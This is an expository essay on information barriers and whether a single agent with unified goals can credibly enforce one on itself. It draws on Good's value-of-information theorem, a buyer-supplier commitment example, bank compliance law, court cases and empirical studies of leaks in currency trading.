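# Information barriers inside a single agent: the problem of self-enforcement

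## What is an information barrier, and why would an agent want one inside itself?

An information barrier is an arrangement that stops information in one part of an organisation from reaching another. Bankers and lawyers also call it a Chinese wall, an ethical wall or a screen. In an investment bank, the staff who advise a company on a planned takeover know things that would move its share price, and a barrier keeps that knowledge from the colleagues who tell clients which shares to buy. Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing an organisation into parts with barriers between them.

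An information barrier can separate parts of a single agent, such as a computer program built from several modules or a government that outsiders treat as one actor. The agent could hold a piece of knowledge in one part and act from another part that lacks it. An agent that would sometimes do better not to know something has a reason to want this, since the knowledge stays available for other uses. But whoever put the barrier up can take it down, and has a motive to do so whenever the knowledge would be useful on the other side. The problem of self-enforcement is whether anyone could rely on such a barrier.

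"Agent" here means anything that chooses between actions. An agent is goal-directed if it ranks the possible outcomes and picks the action that does best by that ranking, given what it believes. Decision theorists usually make this precise with expected utility. Each outcome gets a number, called its utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of coherence chooses as if by this calculation (recounted in Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

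An agent has unified goals when all its parts rank outcomes the same way, so that no part loses from a change that benefits the whole. A bank does not have unified goals in this sense, because an adviser could lose her career over a leak, and the bank's profits would not compensate her for that loss.

### Why free information should never hurt

It is not obvious that a goal-directed agent could ever want a barrier inside itself, because a well-known theorem seems to rule it out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note comparing two ways of deciding. The agent can choose an act now, or it can first make an observation that costs nothing and choose afterwards. Good proved that looking first never has the lower expected utility. In symbols, with $e$ for the possible results of the observation, $a$ for the available acts and $EU(a \mid e)$ for the expected utility of an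 act once the agent has learned $e$:

$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid e)\;\;\geq\;\;\max_{a}\,\sum_{e} P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result and then averages, while on the right it must choose one act for all results. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking, whatever it saw. It is larger whenever some possible result would lead the agent to a better act.

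In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a bet on a horse called Red Rum, in which the agent wins or loses one dollar. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster offers a free forecast. Half the time he predicts a win, and Red Rum then wins with probability 0.7. When he predicts a loss, the horse wins with probability 0.3. An agent that listens will bet after a good forecast, for an average gain of 40 cents, and decline the bet after a bad one. Since good forecasts come half the time, listening is worth 20 cents on average. An uninformative forecast would leave the agent's average gain at zero, no lower.

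Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell shows that Frank Ramsey had already written a version of the argument in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related one in 1931. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues point out in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* (2020) that the value of free information is also never negative in economists' standard models, which makes people who avoid it look puzzling.

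### When others react to what the agent knows

The theorem's most important condition here is that making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the agent's acts depends. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this act-state independence. A lone decision maker facing the weather satisfies the condition, since reading the forecast doesn't change whether it rains. It can fail when other agents are involved, and the paper credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses to the acquisition of information can leave everyone worse off.

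The 2021 blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple example of this failure. An agent can take either a black box or a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look, she put one dollar in the black box and nothing in the white box. If she predicted that it would not look, she put two dollars in the white box and nothing in the black box. The rain does not affect the money, but when the predictor is right, an agent that looks can get at most one dollar, while an agent that does not look can get two.

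Less artificial cases come from business. In *Strategic Information Asceticism*, Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) study decision makers who forgo valuable information because rivals might obtain it through leaks or compulsory disclosure and use it against them. Their examples include Apple, which tightly limited outside market testing before the first iPhone, and OpenAI, which released ChatGPT suddenly instead of testing it more extensively. Both firms kept the element of surprise, but according to Allenbach and Zeckhauser, their products were worse as a result. An agent that avoids others' reactions by simply staying ignorant usually also loses whatever benefit the information would have had.

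### The forgiving buyer

Information can also harm an agent even if no rival ever sees it. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) showed that when it becomes cheaper for someone who pays for work to learn how it is going, the payer can find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the worker's incentives. The following example is in the spirit of his paper, but its numbers are illustrative.

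A buyer has a contract with a supplier. Working hard lowers the supplier's payoff by 2, and having his contract renewed raises it by 10. The job succeeds with probability 0.9 if he works hard and 0.6 if he doesn't. The buyer can see whether the job succeeded but not how hard the supplier worked.

Suppose first that she drops him after any failure. His expected payoff is 7 if he works (a 0.9 chance of 10, minus 2 for the effort) and 6 if he slacks (a 0.6 chance of 10), so he works.

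Now suppose the buyer investigates why each failed job went wrong. An unexplained failure makes her doubt the supplier's ability, which is reason enough to try someone else. An investigation usually removes that doubt by finding a cause such as a broken machine or a late shipment. Since he is capable and had bad luck, she would gain nothing by replacing him, so she renews. If she always renews, the supplier gets 10 − 2 = 8 when he makes an effort and 10 when he slacks. He therefore slacks, and her jobs' success rate falls from nine in ten to six in ten.

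| | Supplier works | Supplier slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer drops him after any failure | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Buyer looks into causes and always renews | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |

This can happen even if she does not forgive every time. Let $r$ be the probability the supplier assigns to her pardoning a failure. Effort is worth $7 + r$ to him and slacking $6 + 4r$, so he works only if $r$ is below one third. His effort depends on the belief he forms, before anything has gone wrong, about what she will do.

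Economists would describe the buyer's difficulty as a lack of credible commitment. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect the speaker to keep. "One failure and you are out" is credible from a buyer who cannot learn the causes of a failure, since she would want to drop the supplier anyway. It is not credible from a buyer who can learn them, because both of them know that she will usually prefer to keep him. In the terms of Good's theorem, the supplier's effort is an event that her success depends on, and her looking changes it.

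Information does not always do this kind of damage. If the buyer could find out how hard the supplier had worked, and was ready to act on the answer, the supplier would have a stronger incentive to work. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) argue that the harm comes from the possibility of renegotiation. If the parties could commit never to renegotiate, being able to observe more could only improve their contract, but this no longer holds when they are free to renegotiate. Crémer later showed, in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen the other side's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

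The buyer would therefore like to be someone who does not look. But she might look after all once a failure has happened and the supplier's effort is already in the past. The trouble with barriers starts with that possibility.

### Eliminate, shield or ignore

*Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance* (Teichman, Talley and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three strategies for keeping information out of a decision. The first is to eliminate the information, either by never creating it (an employer collects no data on race) or by destroying it (a new government burns the files of the secret police). The second is to let the information exist but shield someone from it, for instance with software that filters what a person sees or by leaving the information in escrow with a third party. The third is to adopt a rule that the decision maker must ignore what he has already learned.

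The buyer could forbid anyone to investigate failures, or have the reports shredded unread. She could keep the reports from whoever decides on renewals. Or she could read them and resolve to ignore them. This last option takes the least effort but looks the least dependable. Teichman and colleagues note that studies of judges suggest people often cannot disregard relevant information, though they also cite case studies in which a rule to ignore information did work.

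An information barrier is a shielding strategy, and its advantage over elimination is that somebody can still use the knowledge. Suppose a successful job is worth 20 to the buyer and understanding a failure is worth 5, because her engineers can then correct their own drawings. These numbers are again illustrative and leave out the cost of changing suppliers. If she investigates and forgives, she gets 0.6 × 20 from successes and 0.4 × 5 from lessons, which is 14. If she shreds the reports, the supplier works and she gets 0.9 × 20, which is 18, but no lessons. If the engineers read the reports and the renewals desk never hears of them, she keeps the 18 and adds 0.1 × 5, which makes 18.5. The barrier's gain over shredding is the value of what the engineers learn, which is small here because failures are rare but would be large if a single failure taught them a great deal.

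Ahmed and Salow give a more general reason why this should be possible. After collecting counterexamples to Good's theorem, they propose replacing it with the weaker principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can do this by learning the answer before choosing, but it doesn't have to. Someone betting on a coin made of an unknown metal could program a computer to bet one way if the coin is made of one metal and the other way if it is made of another, and never find out which it was.

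On this view, the buyer wants her drawings to depend on why the job failed, but not her renewals, because the supplier would respond to that in a way that hurts her. Shredding the reports would keep them out of both decisions, while reading them herself would let them influence both. A barrier, if it holds, lets the reports inform her drawings without affecting her renewals.

Large organisations already work this way. Teichman and colleagues describe a government that takes fingerprints or facial scans from passport applicants. People may be willing to provide these only for a passport, so the government gains by being able to "credibly commit" to a limited use, and it may do so by splitting its information among separate offices. They call such a government as a whole "partially ignorant", because the passport office has the data but other departments act without it.

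### Two purposes

The barriers next to the passport office and the renewals desk serve different purposes. One purpose is to protect somebody else's secret. The citizen, or the bank's corporate client, has entrusted information to an organisation that could profit by using it elsewhere. If the barrier fails, the loss falls first on whoever entrusted the information, and the organisation may well gain, at least until people find out.

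The other purpose is to protect the agent from the effects of its own knowledge. The buyer's reports are about her own contract, so reading them would not betray anyone's confidence. But knowing what they say would change how she behaves, and through that how the supplier behaves. She is the one who suffers if this barrier breaks down, yet once the failure has happened and she is facing a capable supplier, reading the report will seem sensible.

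An information barrier in a public tender can serve the same purpose. Trimmer and colleagues describe a city that invites bids for a large project and hides the bidders' names from the officials who score the bids, so that the mayor's political supporters get no unfair advantage. The city has the names but keeps them out of its own assessment. Trimmer and colleagues add that an individual official might still gain by secretly finding out who the bidders are, so what is good for the city can differ from what is good for the official.

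One reason for blind scoring, which doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, is that people tend to use a name once they have seen it, whether or not they mean to. An agent like that fails a condition of Good's theorem, which is that it must be able to carry on as if it had learned nothing. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that this condition matters for an agent that works with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure and judges each option by its lowest expected value. Free information never has negative value for such an agent if it may choose a policy that ignores the signal, but the value can be negative if it must act on the signal.

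This gives people with ordinary weaknesses a good reason for barriers, but much less reason to an agent that can set a fact aside at will. An agent like that, with a single ranking of outcomes and full control of its own reasoning, would want a barrier mainly because of what other parties expect it to do.

Companies sometimes want protection from their own knowledge for a less respectable reason. Teichman and colleagues imagine an oil company whose spokeswoman praises its reserves in public while a manager in the field knows that they are nearly gone. Some American courts consider only what the person who made the statement knew, so the company benefits from keeping the manager's information from her. Other courts combine what all the officers and employees knew, as if the company were one mind, and then the barrier doesn't help. The facts inside the company are the same in both cases, so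 the barrier's value depends entirely on whether outsiders treat the company's parts as separate.

With secrets and suppliers too, even a working barrier does the agent little good if nobody believes in it. Citizens hand over their fingerprints if they believe the passport office will not share them, and the supplier works if he believes the renewals desk will not see the reports.

So it matters who can remove the barrier. An outside-held barrier is one that only another party can remove, or whose removal another party punishes. Barriers in banks and law firms are mostly of this kind. A self-held barrier is one that the agent it restrains can decide to remove. The buyer's is self-held if she runs both the engineering office and the renewals desk and can walk from one to the other. Her shield is then close to a rule to ignore, except that she has resolved not to open the reports rather than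 not to heed them. If no regulator is watching and no one inside the firm would lose anything if she opened them, the barrier depends on her own resolve.

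## What keeps information barriers standing between people, and how well do they hold?

A bank's takeover advisers and share traders work for the same shareholders, who can profit if one group leaks information to the other. The bank's barrier is still safer than the buyer's because it doesn't depend on the bank's resolve alone. Other people can punish a breach, and the employees who would have to commit it have interests of their own.

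### Doors, recordings and legal duties

Securities lawyers call the information at stake "material nonpublic information". It is material if a reasonable investor would find it important to a decision, and nonpublic if nobody has disclosed it to the market. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (2020), from SIFMA, the trade association of American securities firms, describes several ways to misuse it. A trader can buy shares ahead of the news, or deal in a company's shares while someone is making a public bid for them. A research department can put the information into a report for clients. American firms must have policies and procedures to prevent such misuse.

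Part of a barrier is physical. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) reports that the staff behind it typically have their own entrance and work behind opaque, soundproof partitions, and that the bank monitors and records their communications. Soundproofing prevents accidental leaks, such as a trader overhearing a call about a merger. It does little against an adviser who wants to pass on a tip, since she can do that outside the office. Recording her calls does not physically stop her either, but it may deter her by raising the chance that somebody can later prove what she did.

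A bank sometimes has to bring a research analyst across the barrier to the advisers' side, for instance to judge whether a deal makes sense, and from then on he cannot write freely about the company. Compliance officers, who can see both sides, approve and log such crossings. They also keep a confidential watch list of companies about which the bank holds inside information, and compare it with the bank's trades. If the risk looks too great, they can move a company to a restricted list, which bars the traders from dealing in it, but the traders may infer from the ban that something is going on.

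Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves) to have and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. This was the main legal duty that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had in mind when they examined the barriers at a number of broker-dealers. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act puts a similar duty on firms that manage or advise on other people's investments. Many banking groups have both duties. SIFMA notes that most of the broker-dealers in the staff's review were also registered as advisers or worked closely with an affiliated adviser.

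A bank can break these rules without any leak. Lee and colleagues explain that failing to keep a sufficiently strict barrier is an offence even without evidence that anyone misused information, and that the SEC and other regulators routinely impose large fines for it. JD Supra's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* includes the SEC's case against Mizuho Securities USA, a broker-dealer that had failed to maintain and enforce adequate policies. Mizuho settled on 23 July 2018 and paid $1.25 million.

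Punishing a bank for a weak barrier instead of for a leak avoids the need to prove that a leak happened. A tip over lunch leaves no record, and a trader who acts on it can say that he worked the idea out from public news. An inspector can still check whether the bank records its calls and whether anyone reviews the recordings. The bank therefore has a reason to keep its barrier strong even in a year when a leak would have been very profitable. The threat of a fine holds the barrier in place from outside, even though the bank built it and pays to maintain it.

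### What a leak costs the people involved

A bank can leak information only through its employees. Suppose an adviser tells a trader at her bank about a coming bid. Most of the profit goes to the shareholders, and she gets at most a little of it in her bonus, but the penalties fall on her personally. Under American law, a court can make her pay up to three times the profit from the trade, even if she did none of the trading herself, and a criminal conviction can bring up to twenty years in prison. The SEC can also bar her from working for any broker-dealer, which ends her career in the business. Even if no one charges her, being dismissed for leaking would make it hard to find another job with employers who handle confidential information.

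Her superiors can be penalised too. In 1988 Congress made it easier to penalise the "controlling person" of an insider trader, usually the employer or a supervisor. An SEC report on broker-dealers' barriers from soon afterwards describes how these provisions reinforced the existing duties. They cover a controlled person who passes on inside information as well as one who trades on it. The controlling person is liable only if the SEC shows that the controlling person knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it, or, for a broker-dealer, that the firm knowingly or recklessly neglected its barrier and so contributed to the offence. The risk of a penalty still gives a head of trading a reason to ask where a suspiciously good idea came from.

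According to the same SEC report, barriers had long also served as a legal defence. A bank is one legal person, so if its advisers know about a bid and its traders buy the target's shares, the bank appears to have traded on inside information. With a working barrier, it can argue that whoever decided on the purchase did not know about the bid. Without one, it would have to stop trading in the shares of every company it advises or face an accusation each time it traded. The bank therefore gains a legal advantage by keeping its own traders ignorant, much as the oil company does in some courts by keeping its spokeswoman ignorant.

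Bingham's article, which won a student prize from the *William & Mary Business Law Review* in 2013, describes a bank that could face two opposite complaints. Its lending department learns something about a corporate borrower that would help the clients whose money its trust department invests. Using the information for those clients would break insider-trading laws, but if the bank doesn't use it, the clients can claim it failed in its duty to act in their interest. Bingham recommends an effective barrier as protection against both claims, provided the bank can also show that conflicting interests did not affect its decisions on either side.

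These defences reward any barrier that a court finds convincing, and a barrier with a hidden leak is as convincing as a sound one until somebody discovers the leak. Like the fines and prison sentences, the defences work only as well as outsiders can see what happens inside.

### Two barriers that judges did not trust

Clients can also go to court before any confidential information has leaked. The leading English case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in December 1998 (reported in 1999).

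Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, had used the accountants KPMG for a private lawsuit, and they had learned a great deal about his wealth and where he kept it. He had also been chairman of the Brunei Investment Agency, which invests the state's money and whose accounts KPMG audited. After he lost that post, the agency asked KPMG to help investigate what had happened to large sums during his time there. KPMG's confidential information about the Prince could now help a client whose interests were opposed to his. The firm took the job and set up a barrier, with separate files and staff who, according to KPMG, held none of that information. The Prince asked the courts to stop the work.

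The Lords sided with him unanimously. Lord Millett, who gave the main speech, said that a firm must keep a former client's secrets, and that reasonable efforts to do so are not enough. Once the former client has shown that the firm holds relevant confidential information and is working for someone with opposing interests, the firm must prove there is no real risk of disclosure. Even a small risk counts as real, unless it is merely fanciful.

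KPMG could not prove this. It had set up its barrier for this job, inside a single department whose members usually worked together, and the evidence that the barrier would hold came largely from the people it was supposed to restrain. Lord Millett was at least as worried about accidental disclosure as about deliberate disclosure, and he accused no one of planning to cheat. He contrasted KPMG's arrangement with barriers that are an established part of how a firm is organised. These normally involve physical separation (sometimes down to where people eat), repeated training, strict procedures and records for any crossing, monitoring by compliance officers, and disciplinary penalties. Unlike a barrier set up after a firm accepts a job, an established one has a history that outsiders can examine and compliance officers who have no stake in that job.

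Prosecutors are closer to a single agent than an accounting firm with competing clients is. American prosecutors sometimes have to search papers that include someone's confidential exchanges with a lawyer, which attorney-client privilege generally forbids them to use. One solution is a "taint team", a separate group of government lawyers who read the papers first, remove the privileged ones and pass the rest to the prosecutors running the investigation. Both groups work for the same government, which would like the investigation to succeed.

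In 2006 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit considered such a plan in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. A grand jury had demanded documents from a company, and other parties claimed that some contained their own privileged communications. The trial court let the government use a taint team, but the appeals court compared the plan to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse and reversed.

The judges accepted that a taint team has some interest in protecting privilege, but thought its interest in the investigation conflicts with that. Its members might honestly take a narrower view of privilege than the other side's lawyers would, or they might be careless or dishonest. The judges pointed to the prosecution of the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega, where a taint team had let plainly privileged material through to the investigators. The people who hold the privilege may never learn of such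 a mistake. If the team wrongly withholds a document, the prosecutors only lose some evidence, but they can't forget a privileged document once they have read it.

The court preferred to have a neutral special master sort the papers first, after which the privilege holders would review the possibly privileged ones and make their claims. It did not reject taint teams altogether, because when the government already has the papers, for instance after a search, the alternative may be that the investigators read everything. In this case the government did not yet have the papers, so a better arrangement was still available.

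The government lawyers on a taint team could lose their licences too, and they owe duties to the court. The judges were still not satisfied, which suggests that employees' personal liability reassures outsiders less when everyone around those employees wants the same thing and mistakes are hard to see. But judges decide whom to trust with little evidence about how often such barriers fail. Financial economists have tried to measure the failure rate.

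### Signs of leaks in bank data

People who leak inside information don't report it, so researchers look for the effects of leaks. If one part of a bank learns something valuable and another part starts doing better at the same time, information has probably passed between them.

Chen and Martin did this in 2011 with bank analysts, whose job includes forecasting companies' earnings. A bank that lends to a company sees private financial information that outside analysts don't. Chen and Martin found that after a bank lent to a company, its own analysts' forecasts of that company's earnings became more accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. The natural explanation is that the bank's lenders shared information with its analysts. But a company may also become more open with the analysts of a bank that has just lent it money, in which case nothing needs to have crossed the barrier.

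Lee and colleagues list eight papers, including Chen and Martin's, that found evidence of breaches in various settings, and they add that legal proceedings later confirmed extensive violations. They also cite one contrary paper, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), which looked for leaks from investment banks to trading desks in the same group and found no evidence of any. The results may be compatible, because barriers may have been tighter where a breach was riskier. Trading ahead of a takeover is the textbook crime and the first thing investigators look for, whereas an unusually good earnings forecast doesn't send anyone to prison. This explanation is only a guess, since each paper used different data and methods.

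Studies of trades and forecasts also miss some ways of using a secret. *Eliminating Conflicts of Interest in Banks*, a law review article, describes banks that created and sold securities and loans while knowing damaging private facts about the client companies. The gain would not show up in a trading desk's returns.

None of the papers listed on either side uses data from after 2013, so they mostly describe the period before the stricter rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators put the main American reform, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, into effect over several years. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) still found signs of leakage in data from 2012 to 2017, which cover much of that transition. Traders at a bank earned higher returns on a company's shares after the bank had lent to the company than on other shares. Kondor and Pintér (2022) found less direct evidence, that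 investment funds did better when the dealers in their own group traded more with well-connected clients.

Lee and colleagues suggest that Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber may have found leaks partly because Dodd-Frank was not yet fully in force. That can be only part of the explanation, because the banks in that study were German and Dodd-Frank's timetable did not apply to all of their business.

### A test in the market for Israeli shekels

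Lee, Nathan and Wang looked for leaks in foreign exchange trades. Large banking groups often own both a dealer, which trades currency with clients, and one or more investment funds. A fund could profit from what the dealer learns from its clients' orders. Regulators require a barrier between the dealer and the funds, but not between one fund and another.

The shekel market is a convenient place to test this barrier. Israeli law forbids a holding company to own both a dealer and an investment firm, so Israel's regulators neither require nor police barriers of this kind. But the foreign banking groups that trade shekels are all active in the United States, so the SEC can pursue them for what they do anywhere. They report their trades, under their own names, to the Bank of Israel, which does not enforce the barriers. Lee and colleagues argue that a bank therefore does not incriminate itself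 there by filing data that look like a breach, and has little reason to falsify them.

Their design starts from days on which a dealer makes an exceptionally large trade. In standard theory traders deal in larger amounts when they have more valuable information, so these are the days when a tip to a sister fund would be worth most. If the fund gets the tip, it should trade more than usual. But public news can make everyone trade more on the same day, so the economists compare the fund with an unrelated one, which belongs to another group and never trades with the dealer. Writing $A$ for the affiliated fund's daily trading volume and $U$ for the unrelated fund's, they estimate

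$$(A_{\text{event day}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{event day}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

This is a difference-in-differences design. In a made-up example, the affiliated fund's daily trading rises from $50 million to $60 million, and the unrelated fund's from $40 million to $46 million. The general rise in trading accounts for $6 million of the affiliated fund's $10 million increase, and the remaining $4 million would point to a tip.

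The comparison could still mislead if the dealer and its sister fund shared a source of information, such as a data service. Lee and colleagues expect that a shared source would sometimes reach the fund first, so the fund's trading would start to rise before the dealer's large trade. They found no such early rise.

A finding of no leaks would mean little if the method could not detect leaks, so they also tested it on two relationships where they expected to find some. The first is between a dealer and the outside funds that regularly trade with it, which they call connected funds. Earlier research had shown that dealers pass information to such clients. They left out connected funds that traded with the dealer on the event day or afterwards, so that the dealer's own business with them would not distort the result. The second is between funds in the same group, which have strong reason to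 help each other and no barrier between them.

The 2024 version of the paper covers about 20 million trades from January 2019 to March 2024. It measures changes in units of standard deviation, which is how much a firm's trading normally varies from day to day.

| Firm making the large trade | Firms that might react | Barrier between them | Rise in trading, compared with unrelated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
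| Dealer | Funds in the same group | Yes | None detected (at most 0.53) |
| Dealer | Connected funds | No | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealers in the same group | Yes | None detected (at most 0.082) |
| Fund | Connected dealers | No | 0.182 |
| Fund | Funds in the same group, using other dealers | No | 1.80 |
| Fund | Funds in the same group, using the same dealers | No | 3.15 |

The "at most" figures are the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals. Given the first limit, the test could have missed a leak from a dealer to its sister funds about two thirds as large as the ordinary leak to connected funds. The leak could not have been anywhere near as large as the flow between sister funds with no barrier between them, where trading rose by 1.80 standard deviations. The 3.15 in the last row is harder to interpret, because two funds that use the same dealer may both be reacting to something the dealer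 told them.

Lee and colleagues then searched for breaches in smaller groups of firms. They found none among hedge funds or other funds, among large or small firms, or in crisis or calm periods. They argue that dealers who do not share information when it is most valuable are unlikely to share it at other times. That is reasonable, but a compliance officer would look at very large trades first, so a careful cheat might prefer a smaller one. A fund could also use a tip to avoid a trade, which would not raise its trading volume.

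All of these data come from 2019 or later, so on their own they cannot show what the barriers were like before then. The economists have since rewritten the paper around that question, and Nathan (2026) announced on his website that the *Journal of Financial Economics* accepted it in September 2026. The new version uses 25 million trades from 2018 to 2024 and focuses on July 2018, when, according to the paper, the SEC tightened its enforcement around broker-dealers. The SEC settled with Mizuho over its weak policies that same month.

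According to the abstract Nathan has posted, before July 2018 dealers shared information with both affiliated funds (those in their own group) and connected funds. After that, they stopped sharing with affiliated funds but continued sharing with connected ones. The tightly enforced barriers eliminated 99.0% of the profits that affiliated funds had been making on days when their dealer probably had valuable information. The funds had been profiting from the leaks, so the barriers were holding against an actual temptation.

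The continued flow to connected funds helps rule out other explanations. If the dealers had simply stopped receiving valuable information in mid-2018, or if the method had stopped working, the sharing should have disappeared everywhere. The main reservation is that the data begin in 2018, so the period before the change is at most six months long, and the comparison depends heavily on those months being typical. They do fit with what Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber found for the preceding years.

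Nathan and his co-authors find that the barriers also lowered trading costs for the affiliated funds, raised them for other funds, and made prices slower to absorb new information. The affiliated funds' costs may have fallen because the market came to believe that they had no inside knowledge. Anyone who trades with a fund that might have such knowledge risks being on the wrong side of the deal and will want a better price as compensation. If so, the affiliated funds lost their tips but gained a little from the same credibility that the forgiving buyer lacks.

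### Whose fear of punishment stopped the leaks?

A dealer and a fund in the same banking group have the same owner, and the owner gains when one tips off the other. Lee and colleagues point out that common ownership also removes lawsuits as a usual way of enforcing rules on firms, since neither party to the leak has any reason to sue the other. The tip-offs happen in private conversations that are easy to deny. Yet after July 2018 the barrier held. An outside enforcer can apparently maintain a barrier between firms with closely aligned interests, which counts against the claim that a barrier can be trusted only if the two sides have different owners.

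The currency dealer and the fund manager in those firms, however, each have a career to lose. That alone did not keep the barrier up, because they had the same careers in early 2018, when information was still getting through. What changed was that the SEC enforced the rules more strictly. This may have convinced the group's management that leaks would cost more in fines than they earned, or it may have frightened individual employees who would otherwise have done what was good for the group. The shekel data do not distinguish between these explanations.

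A fine on the whole group would also deter an agent with unified goals, if the fine were large enough and the agent expected to be caught. The fear of losing a job or going to prison works only if the parts of the agent have something of their own to lose. The SEC could also question people on both sides of the barrier, and it had recordings of their conversations. An agent that moves a fact from one part of its memory to another may leave no comparable evidence for an outsider to inspect.

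## Why would one agent with unified goals remove its own barrier?

In Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Mikado* (1885), Ko-Ko, the Lord High Executioner of a Japanese town, asks Pooh-Bah, who holds almost every other public office there, how much to spend on his wedding. Pooh-Bah recommends spending freely as Ko-Ko's private secretary, since the city will pay, but says that as Chancellor of the Exchequer he must insist on economy. So Ko-Ko takes him across the stage, where the Chancellor can't hear them, and asks for his advice as a solicitor.

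In *The Mikado*, the Chancellor hears everything Pooh-Bah hears because they are the same person. Pooh-Bah admits that a large enough bribe could buy all the officials he embodies, and one payment would cover them all. *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (Poser, 1988) uses the scene to introduce a discussion of the law on information barriers in securities firms. Poser accepted that the barriers sometimes stop information, but suspected that at some firms they were only a "convenient fiction" for avoiding liability. Those firms had different people in their different departments, whereas an agent whose parts all want the same thing is closer to Pooh-Bah.

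### The argument step by step

The case against a self-held barrier has four premises and two conclusions.

1. The agent can remove the barrier by its own decision.
2. All its parts rank outcomes in the same way.
3. At some moment, removing the barrier has a higher expected utility than leaving it up, if the reactions of outsiders are left out of the sum.
4. Nobody outside will react in a way that reverses this comparison.
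5. The agent therefore removes the barrier at that moment.
6. Others can work this out in advance, so they do not rely on the barrier.

Unlike a bank's adviser, the parts of an agent with unified goals have no reason to refuse to remove the barrier. Each part agrees once it learns that the agent as a whole would gain.

The argument also assumes that the agent compares its options at the moment of choice, as goal-directed agents are usually defined to do. An agent that follows an updateless policy, a rule chosen before any information arrived, might leave the barrier up even when removing it would better serve its goals.

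The argument implies only that the agent will remove the barrier when doing so serves its goals, which might be one day in a thousand. Whether others should still rely on the barrier depends on how much they would lose on that day, so the last step, that they should refuse to rely on it, is too strong as it stands.

### The buyer reads the report

For example, take a buyer who would do better not to know why a supplier's job failed, and who has sworn never to look. Suppose a job fails and she will need a supplier only once more, so nobody's later behaviour depends on what she does now.

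Good's theorem did not apply before the job, because her looking could have affected the supplier's effort. It applies now that his effort is in the past, so reading the report will raise her expected utility if it might change her decision.

Suppose that over the next contract a capable supplier is worth 10 to her, an incapable one nothing, and an untried newcomer 8.5. After an unexplained failure, she puts the chance that her supplier is capable at 0.8. Keeping him is then worth 8, so without the report she would replace him and get 8.5. If she reads the report and it shows whether he is capable, she keeps him if he is and replaces him if he isn't, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.5 = 9.7, or 1.2 more than she would get without reading it.

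The supplier can do the same calculation before he starts work. He concludes that the buyer will pardon a failure with probability 0.8, far above the one third at which effort stops being worthwhile for him. Slacking is now worth 9.2 to him and working 7.8, so he slacks. On the figures used earlier, his slacking lowers the job's value to the buyer from 18.5 to 14. She loses 4.5 because both know that she would later take a gain of 1.2.

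Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan is best when someone makes it but no longer best when it is time to carry it out. The buyer was sincere when she swore not to look, but after the failure, her oath does not change what she stands to gain or lose by looking unless breaking it would itself leave her worse off.

### How large a temptation can a barrier withstand?

Breaking a promise usually harms the person who breaks it, if only because people stop believing them. A simple model of a hypothetical firm, with invented numbers, shows how far that harm can keep a barrier in place.

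Let $g$ be what the agent would gain by using the information behind the barrier. Others discover the breach with probability $d$. If they do, an outside party imposes a penalty $F$, and the agent loses $V$, the value to it of being trusted in future. An agent that keeps the barrier up has $V$. An agent that breaches it expects

$$g - dF + (1-d)V$$

because it gets the gain either way, pays the penalty only if caught, and keeps its reputation only if it isn't. Comparing the two, the agent keeps the barrier when

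$$g \leq d(F+V)$$

| | Chance of detection $d$ | Outside penalty $F$ | Value of future trust $V$ | Largest gain the barrier withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-held barrier | 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Outside-held barrier | 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 250 |

The agent would breach either barrier for a secret worth 1,000. The outside party could prevent this by raising its penalty from 400 to 1,900. Raising a penalty wouldn't work for a self-held barrier, because a fine that the agent pays to itself costs it nothing. Instead, outsiders' trust would have to be worth 5,000 to the agent rather than 100. Better detection would help, but if that trust stayed at 100, the agent would still breach the barrier for any larger gain, even if outsiders noticed every breach.

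The outside party can also tie the penalty to the gain, as American courts can when someone leaks inside information. If the penalty is three times the gain ($F = 3g$), the agent keeps the barrier whenever $g \leq d(3g + V)$. When the chance of detection $d$ is at least one third, the agent keeps the barrier however valuable the secret is. Future trust doesn't grow in this way when a secret is unusually valuable.

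The agent cannot raise the chance of detection just by adding internal checks either. In *The Mikado*, the emperor wants proof of an execution that never took place, and Pooh-Bah signs a certificate naming half a dozen high officials as witnesses, all of whom are Pooh-Bah himself. Similarly, several parts of a unified agent that vouch for one another give an outsider no more assurance than one part would, unless someone else can check their reports.

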